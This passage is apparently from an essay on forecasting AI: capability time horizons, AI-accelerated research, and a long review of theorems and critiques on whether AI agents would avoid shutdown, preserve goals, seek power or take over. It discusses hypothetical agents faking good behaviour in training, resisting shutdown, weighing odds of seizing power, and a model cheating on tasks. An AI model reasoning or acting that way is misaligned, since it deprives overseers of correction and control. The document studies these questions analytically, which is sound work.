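Physical and social delay is the difference critics have developed furthest. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects more than the pace of progress in capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

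Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years. They ask whether regulators could make testing faster, for instance by doing some of it in computer simulations.

A delay often changes only the date of an outcome. The prediction that AI will lead to cures for most cancers could still come true after a decade of trials, though it may not happen by 2030. But a delay also gives other people time to respond, which can change the outcome, as extra thinking time did in the odds games.

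Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, disagrees and sees no clear bottleneck to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Mowshowitz relies on an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably caused most of the speed-up. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this. METR also disclosed that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

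These two positions conflict less than they seem. AI research happens inside a few companies that can change their own procedures, so it could speed up while hospitals stay slow. In addition, the bottlenecks Kapoor and colleagues describe apply mainly to effects that need people's cooperation. An AI in conflict with people would not wait for a regulator's approval, though it would still have to wait for factories to be built or experiments to finish. The bottlenecks therefore give more reason to doubt forecasts of rapid benefits than forecasts of rapid harm.

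### A rating for tasks

METR also publishes the closest thing to a chess rating for work outside games, the time horizon. Its researchers estimate how long skilled people take to complete each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have an AI attempt the same tasks. They fit a curve to its successes and failures, which one can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where p is the chance that the AI succeeds, t is the time a person needs, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the length at which the AI succeeds half the time. It measures the human's time and not how long the AI works.

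This is Elo's formula with the task as the opponent and the logarithm of the task's length as the opponent's rating. The forecast uses no information about the steps the AI will take.

For example, METR found in late 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80 percent horizon of only 27 minutes, which implies that b is about 0.58. A task ten times as long then has about 3.8 times the odds of failure, which is like facing a chess opponent rated 230 points higher. On this curve, Opus 4.5 has a 40 percent chance of completing a ten-hour task. It also has a 3 or 4 percent chance of failing at a task that takes a person one minute, a higher failure rate than any chess master would have against a beginner.

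METR's first dataset showed horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 they were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

Even experts have underestimated AI progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than 40 hours, about a work week. Cotra (2026) reported in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, that the next Claude model had already reached about 12 hours.

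The number is less exact than a chess rating. Some of the problems are:

- **The human times.** METR had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in these times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, so 40 hours might be 17 or 92. The doubling time barely changed.
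- **The curve.** Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.
- **What counts as success.** GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

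The title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), fairly summarizes the position.

A larger problem is that a rating predicts results only against the kind of opponent used to calculate it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google found when their own staff used AI. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This comparison probably overstates the gap, because real work includes some tasks that nobody could finish. If these made up a fifth of the total, a model would have to complete every other task to reach 80 percent.

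But the gap remains at lower success rates. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. That suggests a 50 percent horizon of roughly two hours on such work, compared with a week on METR's tasks. Results also varied by kind of task, as the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding for inference, the running of trained models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

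### Forecasting a proof

Mathematics is a better test of whether the chess argument works outside games, because it shares most of the relevant features of chess. The goal is exact, all the information is available, and luck plays no part in whether a proof is valid. But unlike chess, mathematics offers no assurance that the goal is achievable, since a conjecture may be false or its shortest proof may be too long for anyone to find.

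The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how much the number of primes below a given size can differ from its expected value. On November 20, 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof found with Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A forecaster who had predicted this success would have been right about a mathematician working with an AI rather than an AI alone.

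Alpöge released the proof without a paper, as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Someone who read a line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it all. Two Lean organizations endorsed the proof the day after its release. On November 25 there was still no complete explanation for human readers, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026). Mathematicians could thus be sure of the result without having followed the steps that led to it, even after the proof was released.

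It is harder to predict whether there will be a similar result on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A forecaster who goes by past results might expect a proof soon, because a mathematician working with an AI has just proved the Riemann hypothesis, while one who goes by the current state of the problem might expect no proof, because no approach looks promising.

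Going by the record would be the better method if we knew that a proof was within reach, because failing to see a stronger player's path is weak evidence that there isn't one. But nobody knows whether a proof is within reach. Complexity theorists, who study how hard problems are for computers, have proved that several broad families of techniques can't settle the question. Those results are evidence about the problem, not only about the limits of the theorists' imagination. Neither forecast deserves much trust, and the forecast of "soon" gives no date, so no particular year without a proof could refute it.

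### When checking is cheap

AI has done worse at open-ended research into AI itself. When Kapoor and colleagues had leading agents attempt such research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

A time horizon gives little reason to expect success on long research projects. On a project that would take people 500 hours, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours and a curve as flat as Opus 4.5's would have about a 10 percent chance of success. The same formula does badly on the Riemann hypothesis. If mathematicians had spent 100,000 hours on it, which is surely too low, a model with a 40-hour horizon would have had about a 1 percent chance. The time people need to solve a mathematical problem is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. There is also a selection effect, because proofs of famous conjectures are more likely to make the news than failed attempts.

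Ease of checking explains part of the difference. Developers can train a model on mathematics and code by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check, which is much harder when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) notes. A check also lets a model make many attempts and keep one that passes. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, 500 attempts will produce at least one success 99 percent of the time. If the model can't recognize a successful attempt, it has to pick one at random, and its chance of being right is still 1 percent.

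Models do worse where no such check exists. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff judged in its update that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks.

But some open-ended research has a measurable result. A model trying to invent a better way to train other models can run an experiment and measure any improvement. Each experiment takes time and money, however, whereas a computer can check a step of a proof quickly and for almost no money. The number of attempts an agent can check may therefore matter as much as whether it can check them at all.

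A conflict with humanity looks unlike the tasks at which AI has done best, because an agent could not rehearse all of it and a failed attempt might alert its opponents. Some parts of a plan to win would be easier to practice. For example, an agent can repeatedly test whether a program breaks into a copy of a computer system, so a forecaster has better grounds for predicting success at that step than at the whole plan.

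## Which subgoals are most agents expected to share, and what has been proved?

Forecasts about proofs and software tasks start from a known goal. Developers who don't know an AI's goal can't forecast that it will succeed, but they may still be able to forecast some of what it will do along the way.

In Yudkowsky's example, an explorer could understand the pipes and cables of an alien machine without knowing what the machine was for. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* explains that aliens who wanted diamonds and aliens who wanted paperclips would make very different products, but might build the same cable because both would need to move energy around. This inference requires some order in the aliens' goals, since aliens whose goals changed at random every second would have no use for a pipe that lasted for centuries.

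To make a forecast before the aliens have built anything, you can sort their possible strategies into two groups, such as those that gather more resources and those that never gather any. If the best strategy for most goals is in the first group, Arbital calls gathering resources instrumentally convergent. This kind of forecast is compatible with Vinge's principle because you only have to guess which group the best strategy is in, without working out the strategy itself. You can often guess how a much better player would answer a question with only two possible answers.

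Arbital suggests 90 percent of goals as an arbitrary threshold for "most". It counts only goals that a computer program of 20 to 1,000 bits could express and that an agent could practically pursue. Nobody can run this test, since there are more than 10^300 strings of bits to check. In practice, people think of a few very different goals and generalize from them.

A subgoal can help with most goals without being convergent, because there may be a better way to get the same result. A $20,000 plane ticket would get you to San Francisco, but you wouldn't buy it if a $400 ticket would also get you there. For the same reason, predicting that an AI will mine metal with pickaxes is much riskier than predicting that it will get metal somehow. An agent also doesn't need to value a convergent subgoal for its own sake. Nearly everyone on an airplane has a ticket, but they won't buy another if they have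 nowhere to go.

### Two lists of subgoals

Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracted them. They would study and improve themselves, express their goals as a precise measure of value, and try to act like the rational agents of economics. Almost all of them would guard that measure against changes and corruption. They would also protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

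Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, found the word misleading because it suggests an urge. People don't have a drive to fill in their tax returns, but they do it to avoid trouble.

Bostrom's list includes self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists and still has the goal. But a program that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to survive, and an agent might take on a new final goal, such as honoring its commitments, if others would not trust it otherwise.

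Bostrom argues that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of situations and final goals. He concludes that they "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) points out that the word "implying" connects the claim that some things are useful for most goals to a different claim, that many agents will pursue those things. Thorstad gives the example of robbing a bank. The money would help with many goals, but someone who also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare would not do it even if they could get away with it.

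Bostrom partly links the two claims by arguing that a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it. The agent may still reject a useful subgoal that conflicts with something else it wants.

### Counting the goals that favor survival

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) replaced "a wide range of goals" with something countable. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice, with a finite number of states, such as the possible positions in a video game. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the next state or the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state and represents the agent's final goal. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about the future, so a reward t steps away counts for γ^t times its full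 value.

A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state, and an optimal policy is one that earns the highest total reward. Turner and colleagues define power as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. If V*(s) is the best total reward available from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, then

power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

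Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state. The factor in front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward.

Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or go to a hub, from which it can move to any one of three other states and stay there. Counting shutdown, there are four end states. You don't know the agent's goal, so you treat the end states' rewards as independent random draws from one distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Each end state is then equally likely to be the best, so an agent patient enough to care only about where it ends up will go to the hub with probability 3/4.

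The hub also has more power than the shutdown state. Its power is the expected value of the best of three draws, which happens to be 3/4 as well. The power of the shutdown state is the expected value of one draw, 1/2. With 99 end states beyond the hub, the agent would avoid shutdown 99 percent of the time. But an agent that cared only about its next step would compare the hub's own reward with the reward for shutdown and choose each half the time.

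Real goals are not independent random draws, so Turner and colleagues instead consider the ways a goal's rewards can be rearranged among the end states. Suppose the four rewards are 10, 6, 3 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four end states. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of these, and a state beyond the hub gets it in the other 18. Whenever shutdown has the highest reward, swapping its reward with that of a state beyond the hub makes the hub the better choice. The same count holds for any four different rewards, so most rearrangements of any such goal favor the hub.

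The general theorem relies on a similar symmetry. Suppose the agent must choose between two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. Roughly, if you can relabel the states so that everything it could do after the first action matches part of what it could do after the second, then the second action is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of any reward function as the first.

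In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck in a single "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of outcomes. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score. This version of the result assumes that the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. All versions assume that there are finitely many states and that the agent can see which state it is in and acts optimally. Turner and colleagues caution that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

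Seeking power is also not optimal by definition. In one small environment in the paper, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first action is optimal for only a third of goals, because it is a detour for the rest. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that in many possible situations, an agent's options can't be ranked by any kind of power that could be a convergent goal, so knowing that agents tend to seek power wouldn't help predict its choice.

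The definition of power also assumes that the agent knows the best thing to do. By that standard, you have the power to win the lottery, because you could buy the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a variant that counts only the best policies the agent knows about.

### Agents that don't act optimally

AI systems rarely act optimally in complicated environments. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the counting argument also applies to agents that don't act optimally, as long as they have a property called retargetability.

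We can think of training as a procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces an agent. Let A be the outcomes in which the agent shuts down and B the outcomes in which it survives. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some rearrangement of settings turns every setting that favors A into one that favors B. If n different rearrangements do this, and they never produce the same setting twice, then settings that favor B outnumber those that favor A by at least n to 1. In the hub example, n is 3, because you can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for any of the three states beyond the hub.

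Many procedures are retargetable, including a program that tries each option and settles on the one that seemed best. A program that ignores its rewards and picks an end state at random also counts, because it survives three times out of four. A program that always shuts down, whatever its reward function, is not retargetable.

As with the pinball, you can predict where the random program will end up by counting paths, without mentioning a purpose. An agent can therefore "tend to seek power" in the theorem's sense without wanting anything.

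Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better training methods are more retargetable. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure from rooms full of traps. DQN, an early learning algorithm, explored too poorly to leave the first room, so changing the rewards in other rooms could not affect what it learned. An algorithm that explores well can learn to fetch treasure from any room, so changing the value of a sword or a key can change where it goes. If this pattern is general, forecasts of subgoals should become more reliable as agents become more capable, as forecasts of success do.

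The result also depends on whether you assign rewards to actions or to outcomes. Suppose a player has five possible actions, and all but one are fatal. If you assign rewards to the actions, four times as many assignments favor a fatal action as favor the safe one. If you assign them to outcomes, most assignments favor staying alive, because a living player can reach more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli think agents that can be redirected only between actions are less worrying but also less useful.

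### Agents that learned their goals in training

Developers don't pick reward functions at random, and a trained agent may not pursue the reward function they picked. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to account for both facts in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They considered the set of all reward functions under which the agent's behavior in training would have been optimal, which they called the training-compatible goal set. For the CoinRun agent, this set includes both a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level.

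Suppose this agent enters a new situation in which it can either shut down or carry on. Its training placed no limits on the rewards for states it never visited, so you can rearrange those rewards and still have a goal that fits the training. Start with a goal under which shutting down is best, and swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can revisit repeatedly. Carrying on is now better, because the agent can collect the higher reward many times instead of once. If there are n such states, avoiding shutdown is best under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training, leaving ties aside. With three states, this bound is again 3/4.

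The proof requires a patient agent, though in simple cases it need not be very patient. If the agent can reach one of these states on its second move and stay there, any γ above 0.5 is enough. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that:

- the agent learns a goal in training, and every goal that fits the training is equally likely
- there are finitely many states and actions
- no state has a negative reward, since an agent that expected to lose by carrying on would have a reason to stop
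- the agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training.

The goals that fit the training are probably not all equally likely. An agent would more naturally learn a goal that treats unfamiliar states like similar familiar ones than one that gives them arbitrary rewards. The proof also requires shutdown to be new to the agent, so it doesn't cover an agent that developers have repeatedly shut down in training and rewarded for cooperating.

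### From avoiding shutdown to catastrophe

An agent may avoid shutdown without endangering humanity. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe requires a much stronger claim, that many kinds of agents would pursue something like power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Most people want a monthly salary, but few would rob a bank and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but don't prove it.

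Thorstad also discusses an older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares that deals with resources directly. It divides a universe into regions and gives an agent preferences about what happens in each. The agent will strip a region it doesn't care about if it can use the resources elsewhere, and will strip even a region it cares about if it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there. Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising, since people routinely grind up coffee beans, which they care little about. What happens to people depends on how much weight the agent gives to the region where they live, and in this model its designers could simply make that weight large.

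Thorstad also objects to the counting itself. Suppose someone can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. One of the three harmful acts comes out best under three quarters of the ways to rearrange a decent person's values, just as three quarters of the rearrangements favored the hub. That is no reason to expect a decent person to harm her.

Thorstad makes a similar point by supposing that designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", nine connected states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. Nine of the 12 end states are now in Dreamland, so by the same reasoning the agent will go there and stay with probability 3/4. If that is right, designers can easily remove the danger by adding Dreamland. But if it is wrong because a sophisticated agent would see all nine states as much the same, then we can't infer much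 about shutdown from the number of states either.

The natural reply is that the states beyond the hub differ in ways that matter to most goals, while the states in Dreamland do not. An agent that wants to make diamonds gets none by counting sheep or being switched off, so it has a reason to avoid both, no matter how many states the diagram includes. This seems right, but it relies on the agent having a goal about the outside world, which can't be shown by counting states.

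Thorstad also questions whether an agent could be clever enough to overpower humanity yet unable to appreciate the reasons not to. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. But the thesis shows only that such an agent is possible, and Thorstad wants an argument that people are likely to build one. Arbital concedes that claims of convergence describe the range of possible agents and don't predict what any particular laboratory will build.

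The best reply to Thorstad is that designers may have less control than he assumes. In Krakovna and Kramar's proof, the agent can behave exactly as its designers want throughout training and still have a goal that leads it to avoid shutdown later. But they calculate the probability of this by treating all the goals consistent with that training behavior as equally likely, which is the kind of counting Thorstad rejects.

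*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes an argument that doesn't depend on counting. Suppose an AI has acquired ambitious goals that its developers didn't intend, and it expects the developers to penalize bad behavior. It will behave well during training in order to pursue those goals later. The high rewards for good behavior reinforce the goals that motivated it, so training could strengthen the unintended goals instead of removing them. This would answer Thorstad's complaint about designers, but it is a hypothesis about how training works that none of the theorems establishes.

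## Do the proofs tell us what real agents will do?

The power-seeking theorems rest on counting goals, and Thorstad doubts that an AI's goal resembles a random draw. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts the random draw for the sake of argument and asks what we could then predict about the agent's choices. Gallow finds that we could predict some choices better than chance, but generally not the choice to survive.

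### An agent with random desires

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires give a score to every "world", meaning every complete way things could turn out. You don't know the scores, so you treat them as independent random draws. You expect the same score for every world, and think each score is as likely to be above that as below it. Sia chooses the act with the highest expected score.

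A world includes both Sia's acts and their results. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might dislike stopping to gather resources, and Gallow thinks we shouldn't rule this out in advance. Under these assumptions, given any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. If its only options are to accept shutdown or prevent it, and nothing further depends on the choice, it is as likely to prefer accepting shutdown as preventing it.

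With more than two acts, Sia can be more likely to choose some acts than others. Suppose one act leads to a certain outcome and each of two others is a coin toss between two outcomes. A coin toss gets a very high expected score only if Sia likes both of its outcomes, so the certain act is more likely than either coin toss to have the highest score (and also the lowest). If the scores follow a normal distribution, Sia chooses the certain act 36.6 percent of the time and each coin toss 31.7 percent. No act can be chosen more than 50 percent of the time, because the chosen act has to beat every rival and an act beats any particular rival only half the time. Gallow also proves that each act is chosen at least 25 percent of the time when there are three acts and 12.5 percent when there are four.

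Sia therefore leans toward acts that leave less to chance, but this has little to do with survival. The future might be less predictable if a powerful new agent keeps running than if it shuts down. The agent would also struggle to predict its own choices after improving its mind.

The lean can be much larger when one choice leads to others, just as most goals favored the hub over shutdown. In Gallow's version, Sia sees a different one of ten prizes each day. The game ends when it takes one, and it has to take the last if it has refused the rest. Sia will wait on the first day with probability 90 percent, because nine of its ten possible plans begin by waiting, even though no single plan is likely.

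A similar calculation favors keeping one's goals. Suppose Sia will soon choose between prizes A and B, but could first change its desires so that it is certain to choose A. There are three possible results: it keeps its desires and takes A, keeps them and takes B, or changes them and takes A. Each is equally likely to be the one it likes best, and it keeps its desires in two of them, so it will keep them with probability 2/3. Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

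An agent that likes having more choices won't necessarily try to stay alive. Gallow's counterexample is a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game with Sia alive, or play Russian roulette, which kills it one time in six. If it survives the first round, it gets the same choice once more. If the scores are again normally distributed, Sia will play the first round about 64 percent of the time, and offering it more rounds can only raise that figure. This is because playing leads to a greater variety of outcomes, and nothing in the example makes death worse than any other outcome.

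Much depends on that last assumption. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) replies to Gallow that if a goal requires the agent to keep operating for some time, an earlier shutdown makes the goal less likely to be achieved, and that we don't need a probability distribution over goals to see this.

Clark concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size doesn't give us a prediction. Suppose an agent is sure to reach its goal unless people stop it, and thinks there is a 2 percent chance that they will. If trying to disable its off switch has a 5 percent chance of getting the agent shut down, the agent does better to leave the switch alone. It can also have an incentive to keep the switch working if it is unsure what its goal should be and expects people to intervene when it is making a mistake. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) finds that no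 leading defense of instrumental convergence is strong enough to support the argument for catastrophe.

### Whole plans and first steps

A reader of *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of Gallow's paper, objected that the even-odds result compares one whole plan with another. Instrumental convergence is about what most of the best plans share, such as an early step that improves the agent's technology. Any two plans could be equally likely to be preferred even if nearly all the best ones began with that step.

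A dial shows the same thing as the reader's example of a million small changes to a long list of numbers. Suppose an agent has ten turns to get a dial as close as it can to a target setting. Each turn, it can move the dial one notch left or right, or leave it where it is. Or it can spend the first turn building a tool that makes each later move ten notches instead of one. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere within 90 notches of the start, building the tool is the better first step for five out of six targets, those more than 15 notches away.

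Gallow replied that Sia has two opposing biases in cases like the reader's. Sia leans toward gaining power because more plans begin that way, and away from it because the results are less predictable. Gallow didn't know which bias would be stronger. The reader answered that one could make the results fully predictable and keep the number of options the same, as in the dial example, so that neither bias applied.

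A defender of Gallow could doubt that this settles the matter, because the dial agent cares only about where the dial ends up.

If the agent instead gave every sequence of moves its own random score, building the tool would be the best first step only one time in four, like each of the other three first moves. The chance drops from five in six only because the agent's goal now covers the whole sequence of moves rather than just the final result. Agents with random scores for every sequence are unusual, since anyone who likes one history usually likes a nearly identical one about as much. But an agent that cares only about the final result is also a special case, and people who train an AI not to lie or steal are trying to make it also care about how it gets that result.

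### When is more power better for every goal?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for conclusions that hold under many assumptions about how the agent's preferences are randomly drawn. The draw must not favor any outcome over another or rule out any set of preferences, and the agent must not be indifferent between all outcomes. The agent cares only about final outcomes, and its power in a situation is the range of probabilities it could give those outcomes.

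In the simplest case, one situation offers everything another does and something extra. Suppose an agent can enter either a room that offers A and B or a room that offers A, B and C. A third of agents like C best, so they enter the second room. The others can get their favorite in either room, and if they decide by tossing a coin, half of them enter the second room too. The agent therefore has a 2/3 probability of choosing the room with more options.

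The prediction becomes certain if the extra options let the agent do better whatever it prefers. Tarsney suggests that money, energy or computing power might come close to providing such options. An agent would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get them.

Survival fits the simpler case, with some idealization. An agent that survives can choose to do nothing, and the world will then go roughly as it would have gone if the agent had been destroyed. So the agent loses no options by surviving and probably gains some. Gallow reaches a different conclusion partly because Sia may care whether it is idle or dead, even if the rest of the world is the same.

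Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither option includes all the possibilities of the other. Imagine ten possible outcomes and two kinds of power. With the first, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. With the second, it can give any one outcome a 25 percent chance, and the other nine split the remaining 75 percent equally.

| Agent | Chance of a good outcome with the first power | With the second power |
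|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are good | 100% | 92% |
| Hard to please: one outcome is good | 11% | 25% |

To predict which power an agent will choose, you need to know which kind of agent is more common. Tarsney uses this example to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown.

The problem disappears for an agent that could have total power, because it could then bring about any outcome it liked. Both agents in the table would rate total power at least as highly as any other position. Nearly total power is almost as attractive, because a slightly lower chance of getting what it wants only slightly lowers how highly an agent rates its prospects.

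Whether it should try to get that power is a separate question. Suppose an agent values its best outcome at 1, its worst at 0, near-total power at 0.98, and a failed attempt to get that power at 0. If the agent can expect 0.3 by cooperating with people, it should make the attempt if it has more than a 31 percent chance of success. If it can expect 0.9 by cooperating, it needs more than a 92 percent chance. For this reason, Tarsney thinks the theory predicts much less in a world with many competing agents, where nobody can hope for total power and pursuing power is risky.

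One agent can also have power without taking it from another. In Tarsney's example, friends are ordering a pizza, and each would give way if anyone else asked for a different topping, so each has total power over the pizza. Conflict starts when they want different toppings and nobody will give way. Even if we can predict that an AI will seek power, it doesn't follow that it will take power from people.

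### Are most plans dangerous, or most agents?

Another argument is meant to avoid assumptions about goals. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger of MIRI imagines a plan drawn at random from all the plans anyone could write down, weighted by length. You know only that it would achieve something far beyond present human ability, such as inventing software that runs a human mind at high speed. Bensinger thinks carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone, and that the danger comes from the sequence of actions needed to achieve something so difficult.

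Zack M. Davis similarly described instrumental convergence as a fact about the possible plans, not about AI psychology. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (Turner, 2026) replies to both. It distinguishes instrumental convergence, a claim about most goals, from success-conditioned convergence, the claim that most plans for achieving a very hard goal are dangerous. The second claim could be true even if we knew the AI's goal and had chosen it ourselves.

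Turner, whose theorems make up much of the formal case for instrumental convergence, argues that neither claim predicts anything without assumptions about an agent's psychology. Psychology here means anything that affects the agent's choices, including its goals, habits and methods of search. The world determines which results are possible and what each one requires, but the agent's plan also depends on its psychology.

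Suppose a million plans might work and 999,000 of them are dangerous. An agent that picked one at random would almost certainly pick a dangerous one. A second agent always picks the plan most likely to succeed. If the best dangerous plan has a 90 percent chance of success and the best safe plan has 80 percent, this agent picks the dangerous plan, and would do so even if it were the only dangerous plan in the million. A third agent refuses dangerous plans and accepts the 80 percent chance. Turner calls the difference of ten percentage points the alignment tax. The size of the tax depends on the world, but predicting whether an agent will accept it requires knowing about the agent.

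We can predict where a pinball will end up by counting paths, but the same method would have led us to predict wrongly that Deep Blue would lose, because Deep Blue does not choose its moves at random. Bensinger avoids the simplest form of this mistake by considering only plans that succeed, but his argument still needs a reason to think that an AI's plan will resemble a random one in other respects. A reader of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* suggested that it would be better to start with the simple systems that perform well in training than with all the plans that could be written.

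A commenter on Turner's post accepted that the choice of plan matters in principle but thought a default distribution could still explain what happens in practice. The commenter's example was two gas containers joined by a sliding door. When there are many particles, closing the door will almost never trap more than 55 percent of them on one side. The chance of finding more than 55 percent on the left is about 14 percent with 100 particles, but about 1 in 10^23 with 10,000.

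In principle, somebody could track the particles and open and close the door quickly enough to trap more of them on one side. But "hardly any arrangements are that uneven" is still a good explanation of why you in particular will fail. The commenter thought that "most successful plans kill people" might explain an AI disaster in the same way, but said the discussion had not established whether the two cases were alike.

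The gas explanation works because almost any ordinary way of closing the door gives the same result, and the person closing it can't see the particles. An AI that examines its plans is more like someone who can see them. If it reliably recognizes and rejects dangerous plans, their large number only makes its search longer. If one plan in a thousand is safe, it would have to examine about a thousand on average to find one.

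The proportions matter more if the agent sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose it draws plans from that same mixture, accepts every safe plan, and wrongly accepts 1 percent of the dangerous ones. It will then accept about ten dangerous plans for each safe one, so about 91 percent of the plans it accepts will be dangerous. Bensinger's claim about the proportions, if true, would therefore matter even for an agent that was trying to be safe. It would matter less if training had made the agent unlikely to think of dangerous plans.

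Turner allows for a weaker conjecture, that training an AI hard for success may tend to produce one that selects dangerous plans, partly because there are so many dangerous plans. This is a claim about what training does, so neither the theorems nor a count of possible plans can establish it.

### What a forecaster has to find out

To forecast a shared subgoal, you need to know what sort of thing the agent wants, though not exactly what it wants. Gallow points out that if an agent's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to improve itself or gather resources would only delay the milk. An agent with a ten-year research project has much more to gain from both. The forecast is strongest for goals that concern the state of the world, take a long time to pursue and are never completely satisfied.

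You also need to know what the agent could gain by pursuing the subgoal and what it would risk. This depends on how well it expects to do without more power and how likely it is to get more power if it tries. The same reasoning may lead an agent to cooperate if it has a 10 percent chance of escaping human control and to rebel if it has a 95 percent chance. Its good behavior while it was weak would then be poor evidence of what it would do once it was strong.

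Finally, you need to know how the agent chooses among plans, including which actions it refuses and how reliably it recognizes those actions. An agent with a good opportunity to seize power may still refuse, as most people would refuse to rob a bank.

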